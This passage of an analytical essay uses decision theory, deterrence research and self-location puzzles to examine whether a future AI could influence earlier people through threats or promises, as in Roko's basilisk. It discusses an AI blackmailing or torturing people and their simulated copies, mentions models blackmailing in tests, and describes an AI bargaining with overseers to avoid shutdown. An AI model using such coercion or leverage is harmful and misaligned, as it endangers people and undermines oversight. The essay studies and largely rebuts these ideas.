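The outcome is less clear if Alice also follows a logical decision theory. If she never gives in to threats and Bob can predict this, he gains nothing by being a punisher. Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that a well-designed agent would accept every deal that benefits both sides and ignore all blackmail. But according to LessWrong's page, nobody has proved that such agents would be safe from blackmail or shown that they would give in to it.

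Yudkowsky has suggested how such an agent could handle unfair demands more generally. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one insists on $6 or nothing. The other thinks $5 is fair, so he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. On average the first person gets a little under $5, which is less than he would get by asking for a fair share. The same approach would make threats unprofitable even if the agent sometimes gave in, but it works only on someone who can predict it.

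### Three blackmail problems

An agent's decision theory can also make it easy to exploit. Soares and Fallenstein show this with three stories in which the victim is a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market. In each, a researcher known for her honesty has the AI's source code and can predict it perfectly. A person who reasoned the same way as the AI would have the same weaknesses.

In the first story, evidential blackmail, there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost the AI $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. She then sends the AI a message asking for $100 million, but only in two cases:

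- There is no scandal, and she predicts that the AI will pay.
- There is a scandal, and she predicts that it will refuse.

The message explains all this without revealing which case applies. If the AI follows EDT, it reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal and a loss of only $100 million, while refusing would mean a loss of $150 million, so it pays. But its payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and being disposed to pay is very expensive:

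| The AI's disposition | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay | Gets the message and pays $100 million | Gets no message and loses $150 million | 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million |
| To refuse | Gets no message and loses nothing | Gets the message and loses $150 million | 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million |

An AI that follows CDT or FDT refuses. Defenders of EDT often say that agents who know their own inclinations will avoid mistakes like paying, because they learn nothing new from their own acts. *Functional Decision Theory* retells the story with a householder who fears termites, and points out that the householder would pay even if she knew herself perfectly. The researcher threatens no harm and makes her money by choosing when to send a true message, so a future AI could not use this method on people who lived before it.

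CDT does badly in the second story, counterfactual blackmail. The researcher has a computer virus that would cause a market crash and cost her and the AI at least $150 million each. Once she releases it, only a $100 million payment from the AI within a day can stop it. She hates risk, so she will release it only if she is quite sure the AI will pay.

If the virus is already out, an AI that follows CDT compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI were certain to refuse, she would not release it and the AI would lose nothing. Although CDT doesn't support refusing once the virus is out, it does imply that people building such an AI should make it refuse, and that the AI should pay to commit itself to refusing if it gets the chance before anyone steals its code.

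A simple fix is to have the AI choose a policy before considering whether it has been attacked. It compares "always pay" with "never pay", sees that "never pay" is better, and follows that policy if the virus appears.

This repair isn't enough for an otherwise causal AI in the third story, retro blackmail. The researcher already has the AI's original code when the AI gets a chance to change itself so that it can never pay. She uses that code to predict whether the AI will make the change and whether it will pay. It should clearly make the change, because she would then foresee a refusal and do nothing.

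An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) will not make the change that would leave it unable to pay. It reasons that she is studying a copy of its old code, and that nothing it does now can affect what the copy does. If the copy makes the change, the AI is safe anyway. If the copy doesn't, the virus is coming, and the AI will want to be able to pay. Since being unable to pay would cost it an extra $50 million, it might spend as much as $49 million to avoid the change. An AI that follows a logical decision theory recognises that it and the copy will reach the same decision, so it makes the change, or refuses to pay even without it.

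Retro blackmail shows that an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) will prepare for future predictions of its behavior, but not for those based on information people already have. Bob would have the same limitation if he followed CDT, because Alice read his code before he existed.

### Refusing when the threat has already arrived

The researcher never makes a mistake in any of these stories. *Functional Decision Theory* considers a less reliable blackmailer, who has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if published. She has a program that, once started, will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay. Fiona, the imaginary follower of FDT, refuses to pay.

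Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability *e*. Someone who always refuses then loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average, while someone who always pays loses $1,000. Refusing is the better policy only if *e* is below 0.1 percent. At 0.09 percent, refusing loses Fiona $900 on average, so she refuses even after the letter arrives and refusing will ruin her.

More generally, if *c* is the cost of complying and *L* is the threatened harm, refusing is better when *e* is less than *c*/*L*. For the stock-trading AI, that is 100/150, so it could refuse even a researcher who was wrong more than half the time. But if the threatened harm is a million times as bad as complying, refusing is better only if the blackmailer carries out the threat against fewer than one refuser in a million. So when somebody threatens prolonged torture, FDT protects its followers much less than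 it first seems to. They would still refuse a blackmailer who never threatens people who would refuse, but they might give in to one who sometimes does so by mistake.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the victim should pay in some of these cases. Suppose someone is being blackmailed and can avoid ruin by paying one dollar. The blackmailer is an excellent predictor but occasionally makes mistakes, and the victim is sure that nothing like this will ever happen to him again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who already has been.

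Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept. Which agents do better depends largely on how we measure success. Over their whole lives, agents who use FDT will receive fewer threats and may well end up better off, but among agents who have already received a threat, those who pay do better. Schwarz thinks the second comparison is more relevant to what someone who has been threatened should do.

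He adds that people can resist blackmail without an unusual decision theory. A proud man might prefer being ruined, and ruining the blackmailer too, to handing over any money. Given those preferences, refusing is his best choice even under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows him will look for someone else. Real people who refuse to pay are probably more like this man than like FDT agents.

In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same decision and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. He would rather exist and be miserable than not exist, so under FDT he should have children. The father never predicted anything about his son, so the son's supposed influence on his father's earlier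 decision comes entirely from their using the same procedure. Many people will take that as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

### Who has to predict whom

In several of these problems, a later agent's conduct matters to someone who acted earlier. The table shows who acts first in each case and what that person bases their prediction on.

| Situation | Who acts first | Whom they predict | What the prediction is based on |
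|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The predictor | The woman with the boxes | A method that is right 99 percent of the time |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | The driver | The hitchhiker | Skill at detecting lies |
| Counterfactual blackmail | The researcher | Her victim | The victim's source code |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | Bob | Bob's source code |
| A future AI | Someone living before it | The AI | Stories and arguments about what AI might do |

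In the blackmail problems, the blackmailer acts first and predicts the victim. The demand comes with an explanation, so the victim needs no special insight into the blackmailer. A future AI blackmailer would act last and couldn't send a demand, so its victims would also have to predict it, even if it were very good at predicting them.

The AI's skill at modelling people can't make up for their ignorance of what it will do. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and the woman choosing knows everything about him. She will still find the box full only half the time, whatever she is disposed to choose. The future AI is in her position, because someone else has already acted on a guess about what it will do.

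*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* notes that costless commitment works better when "the opponent" has more predictive power. For a future AI, the opponent is the person who lived before it.

Skill at modelling people could still help the AI with a threat that people had already foreseen. It could punish only those who might have given in and leave alone those who would have refused anyway, which would save it some effort. This policy would affect people's earlier decisions only if they foresaw it too, and it would then give them another reason to become firm refusers.

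Yudkowsky made a similar point on Reddit in 2014, saying that cooperation under his theory requires the two agents to know certain things about each other, even when both are trying to make it work. As far as he could tell, nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up to be blackmailed, even on purpose. One difficulty is that the AI would prefer people to believe in a punishment it never carries out, so they would need very strong evidence that it was not bluffing.

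Research on AI agents suggests what strong evidence might look like. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two AI agents about to play the prisoner's dilemma. A device reads their source code, simulates them playing, and shows them the result. If the agents are rational and selfish, they still defect, because after watching a simulation they know that they are the real ones and that nothing they do now can affect what the other has seen.

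Cooperation becomes possible if the simulated agents also watch simulations, whose agents watch further simulations, with a small chance at each level that the device stops. An agent then can't tell whether it is real, so it has a reason to behave well in case another agent is watching. Kovarik and colleagues found that the same arrangement also lets one agent extort the other into accepting unfair results. But the device needs both agents' source code, so nobody in 2010 could have used it to simulate an AI from 2060.

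### Whether a rough expectation is enough

A defender of Roko's argument could reply that an AI can influence people who haven't read its code. People pay their taxes without knowing anything about the official who might audit them, because they know roughly what tax offices do. The calculation for Newcomb's problem also seems to support the defender, since the predictor needs to be right only 50.05 percent of the time. Perhaps people in 2010 could predict a future AI's actions at least that accurately.

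We can assess this reply by measuring tracking numerically. Let *h* be the probability that a person expects punishment if the AI's policy is to punish, and let *f* be the probability that she expects it if the AI's policy is to leave people alone. Her expectation tracks the AI's policy to the extent that *h* is greater than *f*. The corresponding difference is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, for the predictor in Newcomb's problem, but only 0.001 for a predictor who is right 50.05 percent of the time. An AI that had a great deal to gain and could punish people using few resources might therefore have a reason to do so even if *h* − *f* were very small.

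But a person can strongly expect punishment even if her expectation doesn't depend on what the AI will be like. Suppose a frightening film has left a woman 90 percent sure that a future AI will punish her. She would have seen the same film whatever the AI turned out to be like, so *h* and *f* are both 0.9 and the difference is zero. Making the film more frightening would raise both numbers equally. Taxpayers' expectations do depend on the tax office, because they hear about real audits and would hear about fewer if the office stopped doing them.

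An AI might match people's expectations because it learned from the same stories. Anthropic's researchers suspect that something like this contributed to blackmail by its models in tests. In that case, the stories would have shaped both the AI and the people, much as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The AI could treat its own conduct as evidence of what people expected, but changing its conduct would not have changed the stories, so under FDT it should ignore the correlation.

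A person's expectation could also track the AI's policy through general reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species might independently arrive at the same theory of rational choice, just as humans and aliens could each discover arithmetic. If there is one correct answer to whether a capable agent would punish people for past decisions, a careful thinker in 2010 and the AI might both find it. Her expectation and the AI's policy would then depend on the same reasoning, even though she and the AI had never been in contact.

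This is probably the best case for the defender, but it requires a person to predict how the AI will reason and what its goals will be. Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem since 1969, so someone who reaches a conclusion about it has little reason to think an AI will share that conclusion. They also can't work out the AI's goals by reasoning about rational choice. An AI that didn't care when it came into existence would have no reason to punish people for failing to help build it.

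Logical decision theories don't yet settle whether a rough idea of a future AI is enough for that AI to influence an earlier decision. To use FDT, an agent needs to know which things in the world depend on the output of its decision procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* describes working this out from observation as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. This is hard partly because the agent has to ask what would be true if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't give. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Schwarz doubts that the question has a useful answer. Soares and Fallenstein ask what to do about agents who act on an imperfect model of another agent, and conclude that this seems difficult to settle in general.

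They also describe a game in which a rough idea of the AI is enough, but the human benefits rather than the AI. A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The AI uses updateless decision theory and can fully simulate the human. The human knows only that the AI is a very powerful predictor. She writes 9, expecting it to foresee this and write 1, and it does.

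Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse. The human relied on a correct guess about how the AI would respond, and she would have got nothing against an opponent who always wrote 5. Still, someone in 2010 could reason about a future AI in much the same way. If she expected it to be very good at predicting people, she could decide to ignore any threat from it, and expect it to work out from her records that threatening her would have been useless.

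## Whether the AI would carry out its threat or promise

Premise 5 is that the AI, once it exists, would have reason to carry out its threats or promises, even though the decisions it wanted to influence would already have been made. Yudkowsky made three objections to this in his 2014 Reddit comment. The first is that punishing people afterwards would use up resources and gain the AI nothing. The second is that the AI would want people to believe its threat but would not want to carry it out. The third is that no human knows enough about a future AI to check whether it would act.

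The objections that punishment would be a waste and that a bluff would work just as well both depend on how accurately people could predict what the AI would actually do.

### Punishing people for what they have already done

Yudkowsky's point about wasted resources also applies to ordinary extortion. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models an extortionist who can't bind himself to carry out the threat if the victim refuses, or to hold back if she pays. If carrying out the threat would leave him any worse off, he can't get any money out of her.

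An AI might enjoy punishing people, perhaps because of an accident in its training. It would then carry out its threat, but people would have little reason to help it, because it would enjoy punishing helpers too. Shavell and Spier find that when an extortionist benefits from carrying out his threat and the game has a fixed end, the victim pays nothing and he carries it out anyway. If the game has no fixed end, he may hold back because he expects the victim to keep paying. But once an AI exists, it needs no more help with coming into existence, so it has no further help of that kind to gain by holding back.

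An AI that wanted to punish only the people who hadn't helped would be a more effective threat. But people would need a reason to expect the AI to want this, and its builders would have strong incentives not to build it that way.

The usual reply to Yudkowsky's objection is that an agent choosing a policy may carry out a threat or promise even when that single act is a loss. David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) examines when this makes sense. In his example, two farmers share a lane. One plans to stop helping with repairs because the other needs the lane and would have to repair it anyway. She threatens to let it fall apart if he stops. If he ignores her and she carries out the threat, she is worse off than if she had never made it. Gauthier concludes that carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational.

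He thinks promises are different. Suppose a farmer promises to help with her neighbour's harvest if he helps with hers first, and he does. She is still better off after keeping her word than if she had harvested alone, so she can rationally keep it, even if she is about to move away and will never see him again.

A policy can make it rational to carry out threats too. Gauthier's example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. The firm may lose money by retaliating this time and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. He makes an exception for what he calls apocalyptic threats, because carrying one out would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain. He also withdrew his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence, which rested on broader grounds.

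Under Gauthier's test, an AI could rationally punish people if the help its policy had brought made up for the resources used in punishing them. But the firm adopted its policy before its competitors cut their prices, whereas the AI could not have adopted one before people decided whether to help. To punish them, it would have to act as followers of logical decision theories are supposed to, by carrying out a policy it had no chance to adopt in time.

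### When a policy of punishing pays

Suppose the AI does reason in this way. Let *G* be what it gains if a person helps, and *C* what it costs to punish a person who didn't. Let *P*₁ be the chance that she helps if the AI's real policy is to punish, and *P*₀ the chance that she helps if it isn't. An AI that punishes can expect *P*₁*G* − (1 − *P*₁)*C* per person, and one that doesn't can expect *P*₀*G*. So punishing pays only if

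(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*G* > (1 − *P*₁)*C*.

Suppose *G* is 1,000, *C* is 10 and *P*₀ is 0.2. The table compares a punishing AI with one that never punishes, each dealing with 1,000 people. The AI that never punishes gets help from 200 of them.

| How many of 1,000 people help the punishing AI | Gain from their help | Cost of punishing the others | Result compared with never punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150,000 | 8,500 | 58,500 worse |
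| 200 | 200,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 worse |
| 208 | 208,000 | 7,920 | 80 better |
| 300 | 300,000 | 7,000 | 93,000 better |

The policy is worthwhile for the AI if it brings in eight more helpers out of 1,000, so *P*₁ has to exceed *P*₀ by only about 0.8 percentage points. A very powerful AI could probably punish people using few of its resources, and it might care a great deal about existing sooner. So Yudkowsky's point about wasted resources doesn't by itself show that the AI wouldn't punish anyone.

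What the AI loses by punishing people matters much more if there is no tracking. If people would have expected the same thing whatever the AI's real policy, *P*₁ equals *P*₀ and the AI gains nothing by punishing them. Punishments that use fewer resources would make the loss smaller but could never turn it into a gain.

Tracking alone isn't enough either, because people also have to respond to what they expect. As before, *h* and *f* are the chances that a person expects punishment from an AI that would punish and from one that wouldn't. Let *a* be the chance that she helps if she expects punishment, and *b* the chance that she helps if she doesn't. Then

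*P*₁ − *P*₀ = (*h* − *f*)(*a* − *b*).

If fear of punishment makes people ten percentage points more likely to help, *h* − *f* has to be about eight percentage points for the policy to be worthwhile. People would have to be noticeably better than chance at telling a punishing AI from a harmless one, decades before either existed.

Fear might also make people less likely to help, and then *P*₁ would be lower than *P*₀. A gang that threatens a shopkeeper will still exist if he refuses to pay, but an AI that doesn't exist yet depends on people to create it. If they could see that a design would punish them, they could choose a different one, as Roko recommended. The more clearly people could foresee the punishment, the more being a punisher would reduce the AI's chance of being created.

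This protection is weaker if people think somebody will build the AI no matter what they do. Each might then help build it to be safe, even though all would prefer that nobody helped. Even then, the AI would gain from carrying out its threat only if the threat people perceived depended on what the AI would actually do.

### Bluffing and nuclear deterrence

Yudkowsky's next objection was that the AI would rather bluff. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, notes that deterrence depends only on what the potential wrongdoer believes, so bluffing is generally promising. He thinks bluffing is likely to fail if the bluffer is an unconvincing liar or a group that decides collectively, or if the other side is shrewd and knows the bluffer well.

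Kavka's main example is a nuclear power that wants to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, so its leaders would rather bluff. But they fear that their rival would discover the bluff through leaks or spies, so they have a reason to actually intend to retaliate.

Nobody in 2010 could observe an AI that did not yet exist, so nobody could have told a bluff from a sincere threat. By the time the AI existed, people who believed the threat would already have helped, and the AI could keep the benefit without punishing anyone. A follower of a logical decision theory might correctly answer that an AI can't count on bluffing people who predict it accurately, since they would foresee the bluff, but this applies only if such people exist.

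The two threats also differ in how much punishment they require when they work. If a nuclear threat succeeds, there is no attack and nobody has to retaliate. Roko's AI was supposed to threaten every potential donor who knew about existential risks, and some of them would certainly have kept their money. In the table, an AI that raises the number of helpers from 200 to 300 still has to punish the other 700 people.

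Moral reasons might also stop the AI from carrying out its threat. Kavka's nuclear power has conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate once an attack has destroyed it. Kavka argues that its leaders can't sincerely intend to retaliate while remaining both rational and good, even though forming the intention would be right because it would probably prevent the attack. Roko's AI was meant to act on humanity's considered values, and Yudkowsky thought it obvious that such an AI would not torture anyone. The AI also couldn't justify intending to punish people as a deterrent, as the leaders can with retaliation, because by the time it could form that intention, people would already have made the decisions it was meant to influence.

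### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a simpler case in which an agent gains from an intention but not from carrying it out. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she passes, the money will be in her account by morning and she can keep it whether or not she drinks the toxin.

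The money is harder to earn than it looks, because at midnight she knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink. If she plans to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink. The contract rules out tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to kill her if she backs out. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, because their intentions depend on their reasons for acting, much as their beliefs depend on evidence.

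Gauthier disagrees. He thinks it would be mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin, because such a person can form the intention and become a millionaire. This resembles the dispute over Parfit's hitchhiker, who survives only if he is someone who will pay the driver later. An AI that reasoned as Gauthier does might carry out a punishment for the same reason his drinker swallows the toxin.

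But the drinker gets her million only because the scanner can read her intention. Wapner (2024) considers less accurate detectors, and puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70 to 80 percent for both true and false statements. If a detector is right 75 percent of the time in each case, someone who says she intends to drink will get the money 75 percent of the time if she is sincere and 25 percent of the time if she is lying. The sincere intention is therefore worth an extra $500,000 on average, easily enough to make up for a day's illness.

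If the detector is no better than a coin toss, sincere and insincere people will both get the money half the time. Sincerity then doesn't improve anyone's chance of being paid, and anyone who drinks the toxin gets ill for no benefit. The two chances of getting paid correspond to *P*₁ and *P*₀, and the toxin corresponds to what the AI would lose by following through. But even a bad scanner can examine an existing brain, while someone in 2010 who wanted to know what an AI in 2060 would intend had nothing to scan.

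### Checking what the AI would do

Yudkowsky's remaining objection, about how little people know, may seem too strict, since people often respond to threats and commitments they can't verify. Economists have studied how well someone must observe a commitment for it to have any effect.

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) finds that even slight errors of observation can remove the benefit of committing first. Suppose a large firm would profit from building a huge factory, because a small rival would see it and stay out of the market. Now suppose the rival relies instead on a report that is occasionally wrong. If the rival is already certain that the factory is huge, it will dismiss any report of a small one as a mistake and stay out anyway. The large firm could then save money by building a small factory. But the rival can work this out, so it has no reason to be certain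 that the factory is huge.

Bagwell's result is weaker support for Yudkowsky than it seems, because it depends on assuming that neither side ever chooses at random. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that without this assumption, the game also has a stable pattern of play in which the first mover keeps nearly all of its advantage, as long as errors in observing its move are small. An experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* varied how reliably the second player could see the first player's move, and found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

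So people can probably be influenced by an AI's policy without observing it perfectly. But people who lived before the AI couldn't observe its policy at all, whereas in each of these games the first player has at least done something for the second player to observe.

A commitment may also fail to influence a rival if checking it takes money or effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) finds that in many standard games, making it slightly harder to look has the same effect as making it impossible. If the rival is sure what it would see, it won't pay an inspector to visit the factory, so the large firm can build whatever it likes.

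If the AI makes a threat, people also have a reason not to study it closely, even if doing so would take no effort. In his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky raised the risk that studying a blackmailer in detail could give it a motive to carry out the threat. Some people study advanced AI closely for other reasons, such as making it safe, but those who understand a design best can often change it.

### Why courts and prizes influence people

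Courts punish past crimes partly to deter later ones, a reason that would not apply to an AI that punished people for not helping to create it. Sending a burglar to prison can't undo the burglary, but the threat of prison does discourage some crime. The court existed before the burglary, so the burglar could have known what it did to people like him. It will also judge other burglars next year, and his sentence helps maintain their expectation of punishment. The AI would have no later cases of the same kind, because it would come into existence only once.

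A closer comparison is a retroactive law. Suppose that in 2060 a government starts fining people for having eaten meat in 2010. The fines can't have affected what people ate in 2010, except perhaps for a few who guessed the law was coming.

Prizes for past work are similar. Nobel Prizes had been awarded since 1901, so a chemist in 1990 could hope that a discovery would win her one. If a new foundation gives its first prize for a vaccine developed 20 years earlier, the money can't have motivated the inventor, but it can still motivate other researchers who expect the foundation to give more prizes.

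Even with courts, people's expectations of punishment match the facts only loosely. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) describes a continuing mismatch between the actual likelihood, severity and speed of punishment and what people believe them to be. This mismatch exists even though people can read about trials in the news and may know someone who has been to prison.

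In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin describes a study of young American men who had reached the age at which adult courts could try them. On average, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points. This reflected a real change, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. In the terms used above, *h* − *f* was above zero, but *a* − *b* was too small to detect.

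Threats work better when they are immediate and nearly certain. Nagin also describes a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines. The prospect of going to jail very soon, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Department of Justice's research agency, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the punishment does.

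Roko's threat is distant and very uncertain, and it relies on the punishment being terrible. Research on crime suggests that most people respond weakly to such threats. This evidence is not conclusive, because the studies compared ordinary prison sentences with longer ones, and nobody has measured how people respond to a small chance of prolonged torture.

### Promises of reward

The AI might instead reward the people who helped. Let *R* be the cost of rewarding one helper, and let *P*₁ now be the chance that a person helps if the AI's real policy is to reward. Rewarding pays only if

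(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*G* > *P*₁*R*.

If *R* is 10 and the other numbers stay the same, the AI needs only three more helpers out of 1,000, compared with eight for a policy of punishing, because it would have to reward 203 people rather than punish 792. When few people help, rewarding them takes fewer resources than punishing everyone else, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to oppose building the AI. So an AI that could influence earlier people might well prefer promises to threats, although a punishment that takes few resources may motivate people more than a reward that takes equally few.

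Whether people's expectations track the AI's real policy matters as much for promises as for threats. If people would have been equally hopeful whatever that policy was, the AI gains nothing by paying the rewards, because it already has their help and could keep the money.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a more favourable case, in which the AI already exists and can talk to people. The AI is still weak enough to shut down, and it offers to share the universe's resources with humanity if people let it become superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should refuse because, even if the AI could bind itself to its promise, humans couldn't tell a sincere commitment from a lie, or from an honest mistake about how it would think once it was far more intelligent.

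They compare the offer to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the dealer wants $8,000. If the buyer can't tell which kind she is getting, the deal is worthwhile only if the car has more than an 80 percent chance of working. But a clever dealer who notices she can't tell will bring out a broken one. He might offer a mechanic a working car, because a mechanic would refuse a broken one. Good faith therefore benefits the AI only if people can see it in advance and would have refused an AI that lacked it.

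Programs that can read each other's code can meet this condition. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate even if their programmers wrote them in different languages. People can't inspect an AI this thoroughly, let alone the superintelligence it might become.

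Concern for its reputation would do little to make the AI keep its word either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes were too weak to resist, and a superintelligence might have even less to fear from the people it had dealt with. They also doubt that an AI would keep its word out of honour, which they see as a quirk of human evolution. But developers might manage to train an AI that values keeping promises, and such an AI could reward its early supporters even if it gained nothing by doing so.

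But the supporters would still need a reason to expect this before they helped, most obviously an announcement from the developers. A start-up makes a similar promise when it offers its first employees shares in a company that hardly exists yet. The employees can rely on that promise because they have a contract and a court already exists that will enforce it.

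## Whether simulated copies would give the AI a hold on people

Another version of the argument requires less foresight. Suppose a woman in 2010 is deciding whether to give her savings to an AI project. She thinks a future AI might run many simulated copies of her, each with her present memories and facing the same decision, and torture the copies that keep the money. A copy couldn't tell that it was one, so she can't be sure she isn't a copy herself. If she is, the AI already exists and can punish her.

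This woman only needs to think there is some chance that the AI will run such copies and punish the ones that refuse. She doesn't need to know how the AI works, whereas Alice had read Bob's source code. Like Alice, she could have a reason to give even if she follows causal decision theory (CDT), because if she is a copy, her choice causes the AI to torture her or leave her alone.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) applies similar reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the woman with the boxes, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real opaque box. A follower of CDT who cares what the real woman wins may therefore take one box after all.

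### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga describes a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message, and the Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he ought to think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original.

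Dr. Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but so does the duplicate. Elga compares Dr. Evil to O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes, he can't conclude that it is 1:00 just because he remembers no earlier waking.

Under Elga's general principle, people should give equal probability to any two predicaments that belong to the same possible world and feel exactly the same from the inside. A predicament here means being a particular person at a particular time. Without the same-world condition, everyone would have to think they were as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person, which Elga calls absurd.

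He defends the principle with a man named Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. They make the duplicate whichever way it lands, and both men wake up feeling the same. Elga makes three claims about Al when he wakes:

1. He should think there is a 10 percent chance of heads, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he found out that he was Al, he should still say 10 percent.
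3. If he found out that either he was Al and the coin landed heads, or he was the duplicate and it landed tails, he should again say 10 percent.

By claim 2, "Al and tails" is nine times as likely as "Al and heads". By claim 3, "duplicate and tails" is also nine times as likely as "Al and heads". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45 percent each. The two heads possibilities get 5 percent each, so Al should think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

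Claim 3 is the controversial one. To support it, Elga imagines that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up will remember being Al. Elga thinks it would be a mistake for that person to become confident that the coin landed heads, since somebody was going to wake up with those memories either way.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue that this is circular, because the reasoning about who wakes up is justified only if the principle is already true. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Al may have no exact probability to give. Suppose Mack rolls a die and bets on the horse with that number in a six-horse race. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses, so she should think there is a one-in-six chance that he rolled a two. Then she hears him celebrating a win.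 She now knows that he rolled a two only if horse two won, and she has no idea how likely that was. Al is in a similar position when he wakes, because he learns that the coin landed heads only if he is Al.

Weatherson suggests that Al could treat the two possibilities alike by saying only that each is somewhere between 20 and 80 percent likely. That would help Dr. Evil little, because he still couldn't rule out being the duplicate. Weatherson also shows that Elga's principle runs into trouble when there are infinitely many copies, since their equal probabilities would each have to be zero and yet add up to one. This objection matters less here because an AI with limited resources could run only a finite number of copies.

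Others defend indifference by reasoning from extreme cases. If a man knew that no simulation could have experiences like his, he would be certain that he wasn't one, so perhaps he should be nearly certain if only a few simulations could have them. *Against Self-Location* (2024) replies that his certainty could come from an impersonal fact about what simulations experience. His certainty would then give him no information about which observer he is when some simulations do share his experiences. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) notes that the laws of probability alone don't imply Elga's principle, so any defence of it needs further assumptions that seem plausible.

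### How likely she is to be a copy

Unlike Dr. Evil, who knows that the duplicate exists, the woman in 2010 doesn't know whether the AI will ever run copies of her, so she can't use Elga's principle alone to work out how likely she is to be one. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that it will run 1,000 copies. Philosophers have two standard rules for this kind of problem, and *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022) sets them out as formulas.

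Under the self-indication assumption, she should favour worlds that contain more observers in her exact situation. She multiplies the probability of each world by the number of such observers, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A world without copies has one such observer, and a world with copies has 1,001:

- No copies: 0.999 × 1 = 0.999
- 1,000 copies: 0.001 × 1,001 = 1.001

The total is 2, and the copies account for 0.001 × 1,000, or 1. Her chance of being a copy is therefore 50 percent.

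Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if somebody had picked her at random from a group called the reference class. She multiplies the probability of each world by the fraction of the class that is in her situation. If the class includes only people in her situation, that fraction is 1 in both worlds, and the chance that the AI runs copies stays at 0.1 percent. If it does run them, 1,000 of the 1,001 observers are copies, so her overall chance of being a copy is just under 0.1 percent.

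Self-sampling doesn't always give such a low figure. The table compares the rules for two different numbers of copies. In the last two rows, the reference class is assumed to contain ten billion people and any copies of them.

| Rule | Chance of being a copy if the AI might run 1,000 per person copied | Chance if it might run a million |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 50% | 99.9% |
| Self-sampling, counting only people in her situation | 0.1% | 0.1% |
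| Self-sampling, counting everyone, if the AI copies only her | 50% | 99.9% |
| Self-sampling, counting everyone, if the AI copies everyone equally | 0.1% | 0.1% |

More generally, if the AI has a probability *p* of running *n* copies, her chance of being a copy under self-indication is

*pn* / (1 + *pn*).

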